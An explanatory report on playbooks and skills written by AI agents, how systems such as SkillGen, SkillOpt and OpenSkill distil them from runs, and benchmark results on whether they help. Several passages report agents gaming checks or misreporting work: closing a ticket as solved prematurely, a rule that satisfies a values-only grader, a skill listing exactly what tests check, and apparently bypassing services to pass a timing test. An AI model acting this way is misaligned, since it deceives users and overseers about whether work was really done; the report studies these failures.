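# Playbooks written by AI agents and the codification of tacit expertise

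## What is an agent playbook, and what is tacit expertise?

An agent playbook is a written procedure that an AI agent reads before or during a task. Some are a page of plain instructions for a task such as filling in a form or putting a website online. Others are folders that combine instructions with ready-made programs. A person can write a playbook, and so can an agent that has just finished the task and records what worked so that another agent or a person can read it.

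Tacit expertise is skill that its holder has never put into words, or cannot. Apprentices pick it up by working beside someone who has it. This is slow, and it has limited many difficult crafts to a few people. Each playbook an agent writes is an attempt to put working know-how into words, and agents can make a great many such attempts with little effort.

### Agents and the records they leave

A large language model (LLM) by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In each turn of the loop, the model calls a tool, for example to run a command or open a file, then receives the result as text and uses it to choose the next action.

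The software that carries out the requests and returns the results is called the harness, or sometimes the "scaffold". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is one example. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of a model and a harness working together. A playbook also depends on both, since instructions that call for a web browser are no use to an agent whose harness lacks one.

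An agent's trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's actions, their results, and the text the model wrote along the way. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the attempt ends. For example, an agent may say in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Anyone learning from trajectories has to keep the two separate, because the record of a failure can read very much like the record of a success.

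An agent that fixes a failed software installation leaves a written record of every command it tried, every error message and every retry. People rarely leave a comparable record of their work. A cook who rescues a split sauce, for example, usually doesn't write down the steps.

The agent cannot keep all of this available indefinitely. A model's context window is the text it can draw on while producing a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text the model was trained on. Current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which Anthropic equates with about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

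Anthropic's engineers report that all models recall details less accurately as the amount of text in the context window grows, though some degrade more gently than others. One reason is that the transformer, the design behind these models, relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and ten times as much text means a hundred times as many pairs. Models are also trained on fewer long texts than short ones. The engineers therefore treat context as a limited resource that every added token uses up.

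An agent can work around its limited context window by saving notes outside it. Anthropic describes a Claude model that kept notes while playing Pokémon, recording the regions it had explored and which attacks worked against which opponents. When its context reset, it read the notes and carried on. A playbook is much like these notes, but it is written for a reader who wasn't involved in the original work.

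### What a playbook looks like on disk

The most widely shared format for playbooks is the skill. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing one to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. Physically, a skill is a folder. A harmless one for handling PDF documents might look like this, if its author follows the conventions in Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official description of the format:

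```
pdf-processing/
├── SKILL.md
├── references/
│   ├── REFERENCE.md
│   └── FORMS.md
└── scripts/
    └── extract.py
```

Only the SKILL.md file is required. It opens with a short block of labeled fields, which must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters that covers both what the skill does and when to use it. The body follows in ordinary text. The specification doesn't restrict its form but recommends step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. Optional folders hold reference documents, programs the agent can run, and static material such as templates.

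An agent reads all this in stages. At startup it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, which take up roughly 100 tokens per skill. If a task seems to need a particular skill, the agent reads the body of that SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens and 500 lines. It opens other files only when it needs them.

An agent with a hundred skills installed uses about 10,000 tokens for their names and descriptions, or one percent of a million-token window. If each skill's full body were the recommended maximum length, loading all hundred would fill half the window before the user had asked for anything, and nearly all of that text would be irrelevant to the task.

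Anthropic's PDF skill illustrates the stages. When a user asks for help with a form, the agent recognizes the task from the skill's description, reads the main file, and follows a pointer to a second file that covers only filling in forms. The folder also contains a small Python program that lists the fields in a PDF. The agent can run it without reading the program or the PDF into its context, and because it is ordinary code, it works the same way every time.

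An agent will not open a skill if the description gives it no reason to. The specification's example of a poor description is "Helps with PDFs." In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files and found that 52.3% gave no guidance on when to use them. They also built a simple keyword search over the descriptions of 20,000 skills. Searches based on a skill's own metadata put the right skill first 88.5% of the time when its description was sound and 82.6% when it was defective. The gap is modest, and real harnesses let the model choose a skill instead of using a keyword search, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

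According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a user installs a skill by copying its folder to a place where the agent looks, and the skill then operates inside the agent's session with whatever files, network access and passwords the agent already has. The model itself does not change. The harness determines what the agent may do, and Xiong and Zhang (2026) note in *After the Party* that the same skill text can therefore carry different capabilities in different installations.

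Most skills are short and rather mundane. In the collection that Zhang and colleagues studied, the median body was 687 words long, and the most common subjects were debugging, documentation and other routine parts of software development. At least 14.4% of the skills were explicitly marked as coming from an AI system. The true share is probably higher, because many generated files aren't marked.

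### How fast the format spread

Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the standard's homepage already listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code as adopters, and that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of Codex, its coding agent, by 20 December. By July 2026, according to a survey in *@skills* (2026), large providers were publishing official skills for their own services: 138 from Amazon's cloud division, 92 from Google, and smaller sets from Cloudflare, Stripe and others.

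Growth is easiest to follow in the registries, the public catalogs where authors publish skills and users find and install them. *Beyond Maliciousness* cites a December 2025 crawl that found 15,082 skills on one registry, SkillsMP. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 73,193 skills from SkillsMP and 98,380 in total across two registries. Some months after that, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, put the number of publicly available skills at 1.43 million, nine times the figure three months earlier. *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 SkillsMP alone indexed over 4 million SKILL.md files, more than fifty times its January count.

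These totals are far higher than the number of skills people actually use, because registries like SkillsMP crawl public code repositories and count files, including copies and half-finished drafts. Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of skills shared a name with at least one other. After Zhang and colleagues removed exact duplicates, a single repository still supplied 17,284 of their files, about an eighth of the collection. When Chen and colleagues had an agent search for skills to chart some sales figures, one run returned five that overlapped in analyzing tables and two that both drew charts.

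On ClawHub, where users of the open-source agent OpenClaw share skills, Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings in March 2026 and 65,175 in June. The rate of new listings had peaked in March, however, and by mid-July the total had reached only 68,096. In November it was over 85,000. The top tenth of skills in the June count accounted for nearly half of all downloads. The format spread across most of the industry within a year, but registry counts cannot measure how much useful know-how spread with it.

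Much of what people put into skills is their own working knowledge. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* mentions product managers, analysts and specialists in various fields who write skills to codify how they work. From the start, Anthropic also advised users to have Claude record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, and hoped that agents would eventually "codify their own patterns of behavior" without help. Methods for having agents write skills range from simply asking them to much more elaborate procedures. All of this assumes that expertise can be written down.

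### Tacit knowledge and codification

The Hungarian-British philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic statement of the difficulty when he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was that most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands, yet hardly anyone can explain how, and describing the friend's nose and eyes would not enable a stranger to do it. In 1945, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something.

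Tacit knowledge here means know-how that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. Codification means turning know-how into text or code that others can use without meeting that person. A recipe codifies some of a cook's skill but not all of it, so someone can follow a good recipe and still make a bad dinner. This gap can be expensive. In the nineteenth century, Henry Bessemer sold licenses for a new steelmaking process, and the buyers sued because they could not get it to work. Bessemer could make it work, and he ended up founding a steel company instead.

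For decades Polanyi's remark also seemed to describe a limit for computers, because a programmer cannot write rules for a task that nobody can describe. The economist David Autor named this "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014. Machine learning offered a way around the limit. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from large numbers of games instead of from rules written by experts. But its skill was stored as numbers inside a network, not as advice that another player could read. A playbook has to be written in words, so it passes on only the part of an agent's skill that can be written down, together with whatever the reader can supply.

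The definition of tacit knowledge covers both know-how that nobody *has* put into words and know-how that nobody *can* put into words. These are very different obstacles, but writers on the subject often confuse them. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, separates them in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* by distinguishing three kinds of tacit knowledge.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that could be told but has not been. The holder may never have been asked, may think it too obvious to mention, or may prefer to keep it secret. For example, everyone in a household may know that the front door locks only if you lift the handle while turning the key, but no one has written this down. A guest who hasn't been told will struggle to lock the door, though one sentence would be enough to explain how.

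*Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Scientists can in principle work out how a rider stays upright, but someone who reads even a correct explanation will still fall off the first few times, because their muscles and nerves need practice.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by living or working among its members. Knowing how to speak a language is an example. A grammar book can list the rules, but not when using a first name is friendly and when it is presumptuous, and this changes with the speakers' habits. Collins could not see how anyone would make this kind of knowledge explicit.

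Expertise usually combines different kinds of knowledge. A baker knows that the left side of the oven runs hot, can feel when the dough is ready, and has a sense of what people in the town consider a proper loaf. The first is easy to write down. Philosophers, sociologists and engineers have long disputed how much of the other two can be written down.

An agent working at a command line is well placed to record the small fixes that human experts forget to mention, because its trajectory contains them and it can write them up with little effort. It lacks the skills that people develop by training their hands or by working for years among colleagues in a workshop or laboratory. The difference matters for security as well as for management and teaching. People who study weapons and computer attacks have long argued that instructions alone are not enough to cause great harm, and some of the safety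 tests that AI companies run rely on the same idea. If agents write down what works, which of the barriers that depended on unwritten skill become weaker?

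## How does an agent turn its own runs into a playbook?

An agent can reuse a solution from an earlier run only if that solution is in its context. Researchers have built many systems that automatically write text for this purpose. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts them into systems that condense existing documents, such as manuals, and systems that distill an agent's own successful and failed runs. With either kind, a bad playbook can read as sensibly as a good one, and the difference shows only when an agent uses it.

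Systems that learn from runs mostly follow the same sequence. An agent attempts a set of tasks, and a checker labels each run a success or a failure. A model compares the runs, picks out the steps and warnings that recur, and writes them up as a short text. An agent then tries the text on tasks that weren't used to write it, and the system stores, revises or discards the text depending on the results.

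### An illustration with support tickets

This example is an invented illustration. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle IT support tickets. Dana, who has just moved from sales to finance, can't open a folder. The agent's trajectory, cut down to actions and results, looks like this:

```
Ticket 4182: "I moved to Finance on Monday and can't open the budget folder."

1. Reset Dana's password            -> done, but the folder still won't open
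2. Look up folder FIN-Budget-2026   -> open to members of group finance-staff
3. Look up Dana's groups            -> sales-staff
4. Add Dana to finance-staff        -> refused: M. Okafor must approve
5. Ask M. Okafor for approval       -> yes, after 40 minutes
6. Add Dana to finance-staff        -> done
7. Ask Dana to try again            -> the folder opens
8. Close the ticket as solved
```

The agent fails on another ticket, in which Tom can't open a folder that belongs to the hiring team. The agent finds the right group, asks the group's owner for approval and immediately closes the ticket as solved. The owner approves two days later, but nobody adds Tom to the group, so he has to write in again.

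A model that reads both runs might produce this five-line playbook:

```
Use when {employee} can sign in but cannot open {folder}.
1. Find the group that controls {folder}. Check whether {employee} is in it.
2. If not, ask {group owner} for approval and put the ticket on hold.
3. After approval, add {employee} to the group.
4. Close the ticket only once {folder} opens. Do not reset the password.
```

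The playbook replaces Dana, the budget folder and M. Okafor with placeholders, and omits the ticket number, the day and the 40-minute wait. The refusal in step 4 of the run has become an instruction to ask for approval first, and the wasted password reset has become a warning. The instructions about holding and closing the ticket come from the comparison with Tom's run. Dana's run includes a final check, but that run alone doesn't show that the check mattered.

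The condition in the first line, that the employee can sign in, appears in neither run, so the model would have to infer it. Without that condition, the warning about passwords would do harm, because an employee whose password has expired does need a reset.

### What each step is for

Agents attempt many tasks because one run is weak evidence. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) warn in *SkillOpt* that single trajectories often produce "anecdotal fixes", while batches of runs expose recurring errors. From Dana's run alone, a model might conclude that approvals take 40 minutes and that the agent should simply wait.

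Repeating the same task helps too, since a single success may be luck. Yue Ran Kang and Colton Mikolajczyk, two MIT Sloan students, worked with Microsoft in summer 2026 on an agent for employee support tickets. They had the agent attempt each ticket several times and separated the tickets it solved reliably, in about eight runs out of ten, from those it solved in only three to seven. They then had a model write playbooks from each group.

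Labeling runs as successes or failures keeps mistakes out of the playbook. Tom's ticket was marked "solved", and a model could learn from that to close tickets as soon as the request has gone out. The students' agent made a similar error in a failed run, when it marked a ticket about sticking laptop keys as solved. In a successful run, it put the ticket on hold. Benchmarks usually come with automatic checks of the outcome. Elsewhere, a second model often judges the runs, and its errors can end up in the playbook.

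Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkillGen* for comparing successful and failed runs, because failures alone can produce misleading advice and successes alone don't reveal what the agent is missing. In the MIT project, a playbook from tickets the agent solved only some of the time still raised success on hard new tickets from 32.5% to 45.8%, almost matching the 46.7% from tickets it solved reliably. But once the students added worked examples, the playbook from reliably solved tickets reached 59.2%, while the one from inconsistently solved tickets reached only 46.7%.

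To turn its runs into a playbook, an agent has to find the right level of detail. The playbook must be general enough to use on the next team's folder, which rules out naming M. Okafor, but more specific than "resolve the access problem," which wouldn't help with any folder. It also has to be short enough to leave room in the context window for the task.

Testing catches playbooks that look right but don't work. *SkillGenBench* (2026) found that generated skills often have the right structural components but fail when an agent tries to carry them out. Testing on new tasks also shows whether a playbook has merely memorized the old ones. Rerunning tasks isn't always practical, since a company can't keep locking an employee out of a folder to test a playbook. *TeleTune* (2026) instead uses stored logs, setting some aside and keeping an edit only if it improves results on those.

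A stored playbook needs a scope, because a rule that helps with one family of tasks may hurt with another. *RIZZ* (2026) therefore keeps separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, broader families and the whole agent, and looks for evidence across groups before it promotes a rule. Playbooks are also awkward to revise, since most systems edit or replace the text as a whole. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) points out that this makes it difficult to undo one part on its own.

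### From stored programs to evolving playbooks

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, played Minecraft. It used GPT-4 to write a small program for each task, such as crafting a stone shovel, then ran the program in the game and revised it in response to error messages. When a second GPT-4 instance judged the task complete, Voyager stored the program in a library under a description of what it did. For a new task, it retrieved the five most relevant programs and could build larger ones from them. If four rounds of revision didn't produce a working program, it moved on to another task.

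The judging step was the most important form of feedback. Without it, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of items. The judge also made mistakes, such as failing to recognize spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to websites and stored written routines. After a run in which the agent buys dry cat food, the system extracts the smaller routine of searching for a product and replaces "dry cat food" with the placeholder "{product-name}". Later routines build on earlier ones. For example, after the agent learned to find a place by name on a map site, it extended that routine to look up the place's zip code.

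Without human-labeled examples, Agent Workflow Memory relies on a model to judge which runs succeeded, and it learns only from those. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes it for having no way to learn from failures, recoveries or inefficient runs. In the support-ticket example, such a system would ignore Tom's run and might well copy the useless password reset from Dana's.

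*ReasoningBank* (2025) draws general strategies from both successes and failures. It also has the agent attempt a task in several different ways and learn by comparing the attempts. The drawback, according to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), is that the resulting store grows quickly and takes up many tokens, whereas the store in Agent Workflow Memory grows only as the agent meets new kinds of routine.

A growing text can also suddenly get worse. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier memory system in which a model rewrote all of its notes at every step. At one step the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. The researchers named this "context collapse".

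Their own system builds what they call "evolving playbooks" from short, separate entries, each with counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One model instance attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook without ever rewriting the whole text, and a further step removes near-duplicates. The researchers wanted to preserve detail because they had also seen automatic optimizers drift toward short, generic instructions.

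### SkillGen: setting failures beside successes

SkillGen starts by running the agent on a set of tasks without any playbook. It draws lessons from about 70% of these tasks and keeps the rest for testing. For each failed run, a model writes a short account of the root cause. The system then groups similar failures and describes what those in each group have in common, where the runs tend to go wrong, and what rule would have prevented the failures. It handles successes in much the same way. In one simulation of household chores, the largest group contained 65 failures in which the agent began sensibly but skipped a later step it needed, such as turning on a lamp before inspecting something.

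Group summaries can miss a small action that decided the outcome, so SkillGen also pairs each failure with the most similar success. If both involve the same type of task, a model compares the two full trajectories and notes what the agent did in one but not the other. Dana's and Tom's tickets would make a natural pair. The model that writes the playbook works from these notes and the group summaries, not from the trajectories. The playbook has three parts: the context of the task, patterns that led to success and lessons from failure.

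Next, the agent attempts the test tasks again with the playbook. Ma and colleagues call a task that it newly solves a repair, and a task that it used to solve but now fails a regression. The measure that decides the playbook's fate is

*net gain = repairs − regressions*

Suppose the support agent solves 20 of 40 test tickets on its own. With the playbook, it solves nine of the tickets it had failed but fails four it had solved. The net gain is five tickets, or 12.5 percentage points. In the main experiments, a playbook had to gain at least two tasks or 5% of the test set, whichever was larger. For 40 tickets, both equal two, so this playbook would pass. If the agent had failed eight of the tickets it had solved, instead of four, the net gain would have been one. SkillGen would then have marked the playbook "deprecated", and the agent would have continued without it.

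Counting repairs and regressions separately also helps with revision. A model examines both kinds of case, along with the remaining failures, and recommends what to keep, remove, add or emphasize. SkillGen repeats this for up to eight rounds and keeps the best version instead of the latest. By the eighth round, agents did 3.1 points worse on average with the latest version than with no playbook, but 8.1 points better with the best version so far.

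Those figures come from the same test tasks that SkillGen uses to pick the winner, so they somewhat overstate how well it works, because the highest of eight noisy scores is usually a little too high. The researchers therefore measured final results on a third set of tasks, where a few accepted playbooks did harm. With one playbook, a small Llama model completed 51 household tasks that it had failed without it, but failed 57 that it had previously completed.

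This process produces one readable text for each combination of model and task type, at an average cost of about $8.20. The agent never receives the losing drafts.

### SkillOpt: small edits and a strict gate

SkillOpt adjusts the playbook in small steps while tracking a score, roughly as machine learning adjusts a model's internal numbers. One model performs the tasks and never changes. A second model, the optimizer, reads the trajectories and proposes edits to the playbook. According to Microsoft's *SkillOpt* article, this approach is needed because playbooks tend to grow longer and drift with each uncontrolled rewrite, and a revision that looks reasonable can make the agent worse without anyone noticing.

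In a typical step, the agent attempts 40 tasks with the current playbook. The optimizer reviews the runs in groups of eight, looking separately at failures for what to correct and at successes for what to preserve. It then merges and ranks the suggested edits and applies only the top few, up to a limit that falls from four to two during training. Each edit adds, deletes or replaces a passage.

The agent then attempts a held-out set of tasks with the edited playbook. SkillOpt adopts the new version only if it scores strictly higher than the current one. For example, if the optimizer proposed closing every support ticket within a day, the agent would close held-out tickets that were still waiting for approval, and the score would fall. SkillOpt would restore the old text and record both the edit and the drop in score, so that the optimizer could avoid repeating the mistake during that pass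 through the training tasks.

A slower cycle runs after each full pass. The agent attempts the same 20 tasks with the old and the new playbook, and the optimizer writes longer-term lessons into a part of the text that ordinary edits cannot change. The optimizer also keeps private notes on which kinds of edit tend to work. When Yang and colleagues removed both the slower cycle and the private notes, the score on a spreadsheet benchmark fell from 77.5 to 55.0.

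Removing the limit on edits lowered the score by only 1.8 points on the same benchmark. Differences of a few points may be noise, since what appears to be the same default setting scored 61.3 in one comparison on a mathematics benchmark and 56.5 in another. The evidence for the slow cycle is considerably stronger than for any particular edit limit.

Very little of what the optimizer proposes ends up in the final playbook. In six runs that the researchers examined closely, the final playbooks contained between 379 and 1,995 tokens and came from one to four accepted updates. They don't include the optimizer's notes or the rejected edits from training. Like this system, Agentic Context Engineering avoids rewriting everything at once, though it favors long, detailed playbooks over short ones.

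A strict gate can still accept a bad rule if its score measures the wrong thing. The spreadsheet playbook included a rule to write computed values into cells even when the request mentioned formulas, because the automatic grader read only the values. That rule would make the result worse for someone who wanted a spreadsheet that updates itself. The gate also doesn't check for safety. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) notes that the gate can adopt an edit that makes an agent better at a malicious objective.

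### OpenSkill: working without supplied answers

SkillOpt and similar optimizers all learn from task outcomes (*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, 2026), so somebody has to supply a way to score the runs. In *OpenSkill*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked what an agent can do with only a task description, its tools and access to public sources, without past successes or an answer key.

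OpenSkill first searches documentation, code repositories, papers and web pages for knowledge to put in the playbook and for facts that a test can check, such as the number of rows in a well-known dataset or the output format that a program's manual describes. The agent drafts the playbook, and a separate model session turns the checkable facts into automatic tests. The agent then performs the task with the draft. If a test fails, a model decides whether the cause is a faulty instruction or missing knowledge, and if knowledge is missing, the system searches again. The process stops when every test passes or after three rounds of revision.

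For Dana's ticket, public documentation would probably explain that groups control access to folders, but it wouldn't include this company's requirement for M. Okafor's approval. The agent could learn about that only by trying or from a colleague.

OpenSkill's homemade tests are a rough guide to whether an attempt will pass the real, hidden ones. The two agreed in 60.7% of 84 cases, while predicting failure every time would have been right in 51.2%. Of the 58 attempts that passed the homemade tests, 25 scored zero on the real ones. In a sample of 15 tasks, a model judged that the homemade tests covered 120 of the 135 points the human test writers had in mind. They tended to miss qualities that take expertise to assess, such as whether a set of categories is coherent.

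More practice against imperfect tests can make an agent perform worse. On a benchmark of social reasoning, the agent scored 82.7% when OpenSkill allowed up to three rounds of revision, 79.9% with up to five and 78.0% with up to ten. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to playbooks that fit the homemade tests too closely. OpenSkill also edits its playbook in place and deploys the last version, so it can lose a better earlier draft. Three rounds leave few chances for this, but SkillGen's results suggest that the loss would grow with more rounds.

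## Do playbooks written by agents work, and do they help other agents?

Experiments on agent-written playbooks have had mixed results, partly because of when the agents wrote them. In the first large benchmark for skills, in early 2026, expert-curated skills raised agents' pass rates by two-thirds, but skills that the agents wrote for themselves before trying the task didn't help on average. Later that year, several research groups measured large gains from agent-written skills, in one case larger than those from human-written ones.

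### Skills written before the task

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 tasks from 11 fields, including healthcare, finance and software engineering. Each task has a human-written instruction, an isolated computing environment and automatic pass-or-fail tests. The accompanying skills explain how to do that kind of work. They are not allowed to contain the task's file names, constants or exact commands, because an agent could then copy the answer. The instruction doesn't mention the skills, so the agent has to notice them and decide to use them.

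The researchers tested seven combinations of model and harness in 7,308 runs. With the curated skills, the average pass rate rose from 24.3% to 40.6%. The gain was 51.9 percentage points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering. On 16 tasks, the agents did worse with the skills.

For the self-written condition, Li and colleagues removed the curated skills and told the agent to write down any relevant procedures before it started. Five of the seven combinations could run this condition, and they passed 21.0% of the time, compared with 22.3% without any skill. Many of the procedures were too vague to be useful. One typical instruction was to "use pandas for data processing", without specifying which functions of this common programming library to use.

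An agent in this condition has no runs to learn from, so it can write down only what its model already knows. In the earlier support-ticket example, it would have to write the playbook before seeing Dana's ticket, so it couldn't know that M. Okafor has to approve new members of the group. The curated skills drew on experience of doing the work. The comparison therefore shows that a model gains nothing from writing down what it already knows, but it doesn't measure what the model could gain from recording what it learned on the job.

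Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) later published a larger version of the benchmark, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. The models were much stronger by then, but curated skills helped almost exactly as much as before, raising the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Self-written skills did worse, lowering the pass rate by between 8.1 and 11.5 points in the three combinations the researchers tested.

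In this version, one session of the agent writes the skill and a fresh session does the task with it. The writer may look around the environment but has orders not to solve the task, so it still works without the benefit of an attempt. When the researchers read a small sample of runs, they found several different problems:

- In 10 of 12 runs by the Codex and Gemini agents, the second session never opened the skill.
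- In a task about converting a 3D model, the writer produced a correct file along the way, left it in a temporary folder as its orders required, and used up the run before the real attempt had produced anything.
- One skill insisted that a 3D scan was in millimeters, and the agent's figure for the object's mass came out wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The researchers later changed the test to accept the millimeter reading as well, so the task itself may have been ambiguous.)
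- The clearest success was close to cheating. The writer had access to the environment where the grading took place, and its skill listed the exact parts of the web page that the tests would check.

A skill that an agent never opens is unlikely to lower its pass rate by 11 points, so the size of the drop for Codex and Gemini remains unexplained. The second version is even weaker evidence than the first about how well agents write skills, because much of what went wrong was unrelated to the skills' content.

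### Skills distilled from real runs

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that an agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and collected both kinds of run. For each task, they put together sets of five runs, ranging from five successes to five failures, and had a model distill each set into a skill. The agent then attempted the same tasks again with the skill available.

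The experiment used two agents, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks came from SkillsBench and from two collections of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 2 and Terminal-Bench Pro. These are the pass rates without a skill and with skills from the two extreme sets:

| Tasks | Agent | No skill | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
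| Terminal-Bench 2 | Codex | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Gemini | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| SkillsBench | Codex | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| SkillsBench | Gemini | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | Codex | 53.9% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | Gemini | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

In all six cases, skills from successful runs raised scores, by 10.8 to 29.2 points, and skills from failed runs lowered them. Including a few failed runs among the successful ones did little harm. Codex's best score on Terminal-Bench Pro, 79.4%, came with a skill from four successes and one failure, which fits SkillGen's argument for comparing successes with failures.

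Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the writing model needs to know which runs succeeded. With three successes and two failures, hiding the labels cut Gemini's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 74.6% to 40.0%. Confusing failures with successes can't explain the whole drop, because the rate also fell from 79.2% to 42.3% when all five runs were successes. The different instructions that the writing model received in the two conditions may explain part of it.

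The researchers also tested giving the agent cleaned-up records of the same five runs, which they call workflow memory, instead of a skill. Across 528 matched comparisons, the agent succeeded 61.9% of the time with a skill, 55.9% with workflow memory and 59.1% with neither. Skills outperformed workflow memory by 6.06 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4). Since both came from the same runs, the difference comes from rewriting the runs as a skill. The long records also slowed the agent down, and it ran out of time in 10.6% of cases with workflow memory, compared with 4.4% with a skill.

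Skills beat no help by only 2.84 points (interval −2.3 to 8.0), so these comparisons don't establish that skills helped on average. The average gives equal weight to all six mixtures of successes and failures, including the ones that produced harmful skills. Anyone who can tell good runs from bad would leave those mixtures out, and the table is a better guide to the results they would get.

All of these results are for the tasks that the skills came from. They show that an agent that sometimes solves a task can write notes that help it solve that task more often. This is useful for a company that handles the same few kinds of ticket every day, but it doesn't show that the agent has learned a method it can use on new tasks.

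### Steadier work, few new facts

To find out why skills helped, Jiang and colleagues had a language model read each matched set of runs and classify what the skill had contributed. In 65.7% of cases, the skill provided what they call a procedural anchor, such as an order of steps or a plan for checking the result. It supplied knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5% of cases.

One of their examples is a slow online shop. The agent has to bring the checkout time below 800 milliseconds while still contacting several outside services. Without help, it got the time down to 7 milliseconds, which the test flagged as a sign that it had probably bypassed the services. With workflow memory, it contacted all of them but kept one request waiting unnecessarily, and the checkout took 915 milliseconds. With the skill, which advised starting each request as soon as the information it depends on arrives,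 the checkout took about 710 milliseconds and the agent passed. A competent programmer would know this technique, and presumably the model does too, but the agent applied it fully only when it had the skill.

Skills reduced some kinds of failure much more than others. Problems setting up the computing environment fell from 5.3% of outcomes without skills to 0.2% with them, and output in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in a solution's logic barely changed, from 8.3% to 7.4%. In 10.0% of cases, skills led to a new kind of failure, in which the agent ignored the guidance or applied it where it didn't fit.

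These percentages come from a language model's classifications. A person checked the categories of success and failure and agreed with 95.8% of the model's labels, but that check didn't cover the classification of what each skill contributed. Procedures and facts are also hard to separate. For example, "Ask the group's owner for approval first" is a step in a procedure, but it also gives the agent a fact about the company.

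The 4.5% figure probably doesn't apply to playbooks in general. Jiang and colleagues used only tasks that the agent could already solve some of the time, so it had most of the knowledge it needed. Some of the curated skills in SkillsBench supplied more of the necessary knowledge. In one task, the agent has to identify flood risks from river measurements. Without a skill, agents improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With the curated skill, which named the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and explained how to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

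An agent's own playbook mostly makes it more reliable at tasks it can already do. A playbook from a more experienced person or a stronger agent can also let it do tasks it couldn't do before. This second effect matters more for questions about how expertise spreads, but experiments in which an agent reuses its own notes provide little evidence about it.

### Finding the right skill in a library

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the agent the right skill. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that in ordinary use, an agent chooses from whatever skills are installed and often carries memories of earlier work. It proposes a benchmark that varies both conditions, with research tasks from materials science and biology.

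Jiang and colleagues tested one part of this problem by placing the right skill in libraries of 5 to 100 skills. They measured precision, the share of the skills an agent used that were right for the task. Averaged over two agents, precision fell from 29.6% in the smallest libraries to 3.3% in the largest. The pass rate hardly changed, going from 36.4% to 39.3%.

Both agents usually opened the right skill along with many others, so the fall in precision is less serious than it sounds. If a library of a hundred skills contains one right answer, an agent that opens all of them has a precision of 1%. Gemini's precision was 0.7%, so it probably opened nearly everything. Codex was more selective, but its precision also fell, from 42.3% to 5.9%. The main drawback of opening so many skills is the context they use. The median public skill is about 1,200 tokens long, according to Li and colleagues,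 so reading a hundred takes roughly 120,000 tokens.

The stable pass rate is also hard to interpret because the experiment had no condition without a library. Agents may be able to find what they need among a hundred skills, or get enough help from related ones. The skills may also have made little difference to begin with.

When the researchers asked the agents only to name the skills they would use, without doing the task, having similar skills in the library hurt precision more than having many skills. Precision stayed around 80% for most library sizes when the other skills were unrelated, but when they were similar, Codex's precision was 51.9% in a library of five and 31.9% in a library of a hundred. The large share of skills with duplicate names in the public registries suggests that many skills there are similar.

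### Giving one agent's skills to another

In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a skill helps an agent that didn't write it. Their system writes skills, tests them where it can, and keeps notes on how each one performs. They gave its skills to a different agent, Hermes, without adapting them. Hermes's score on SkillsBench rose from 37.24% to 51.90%, compared with 48.02% when it used the benchmark's human-written skills.

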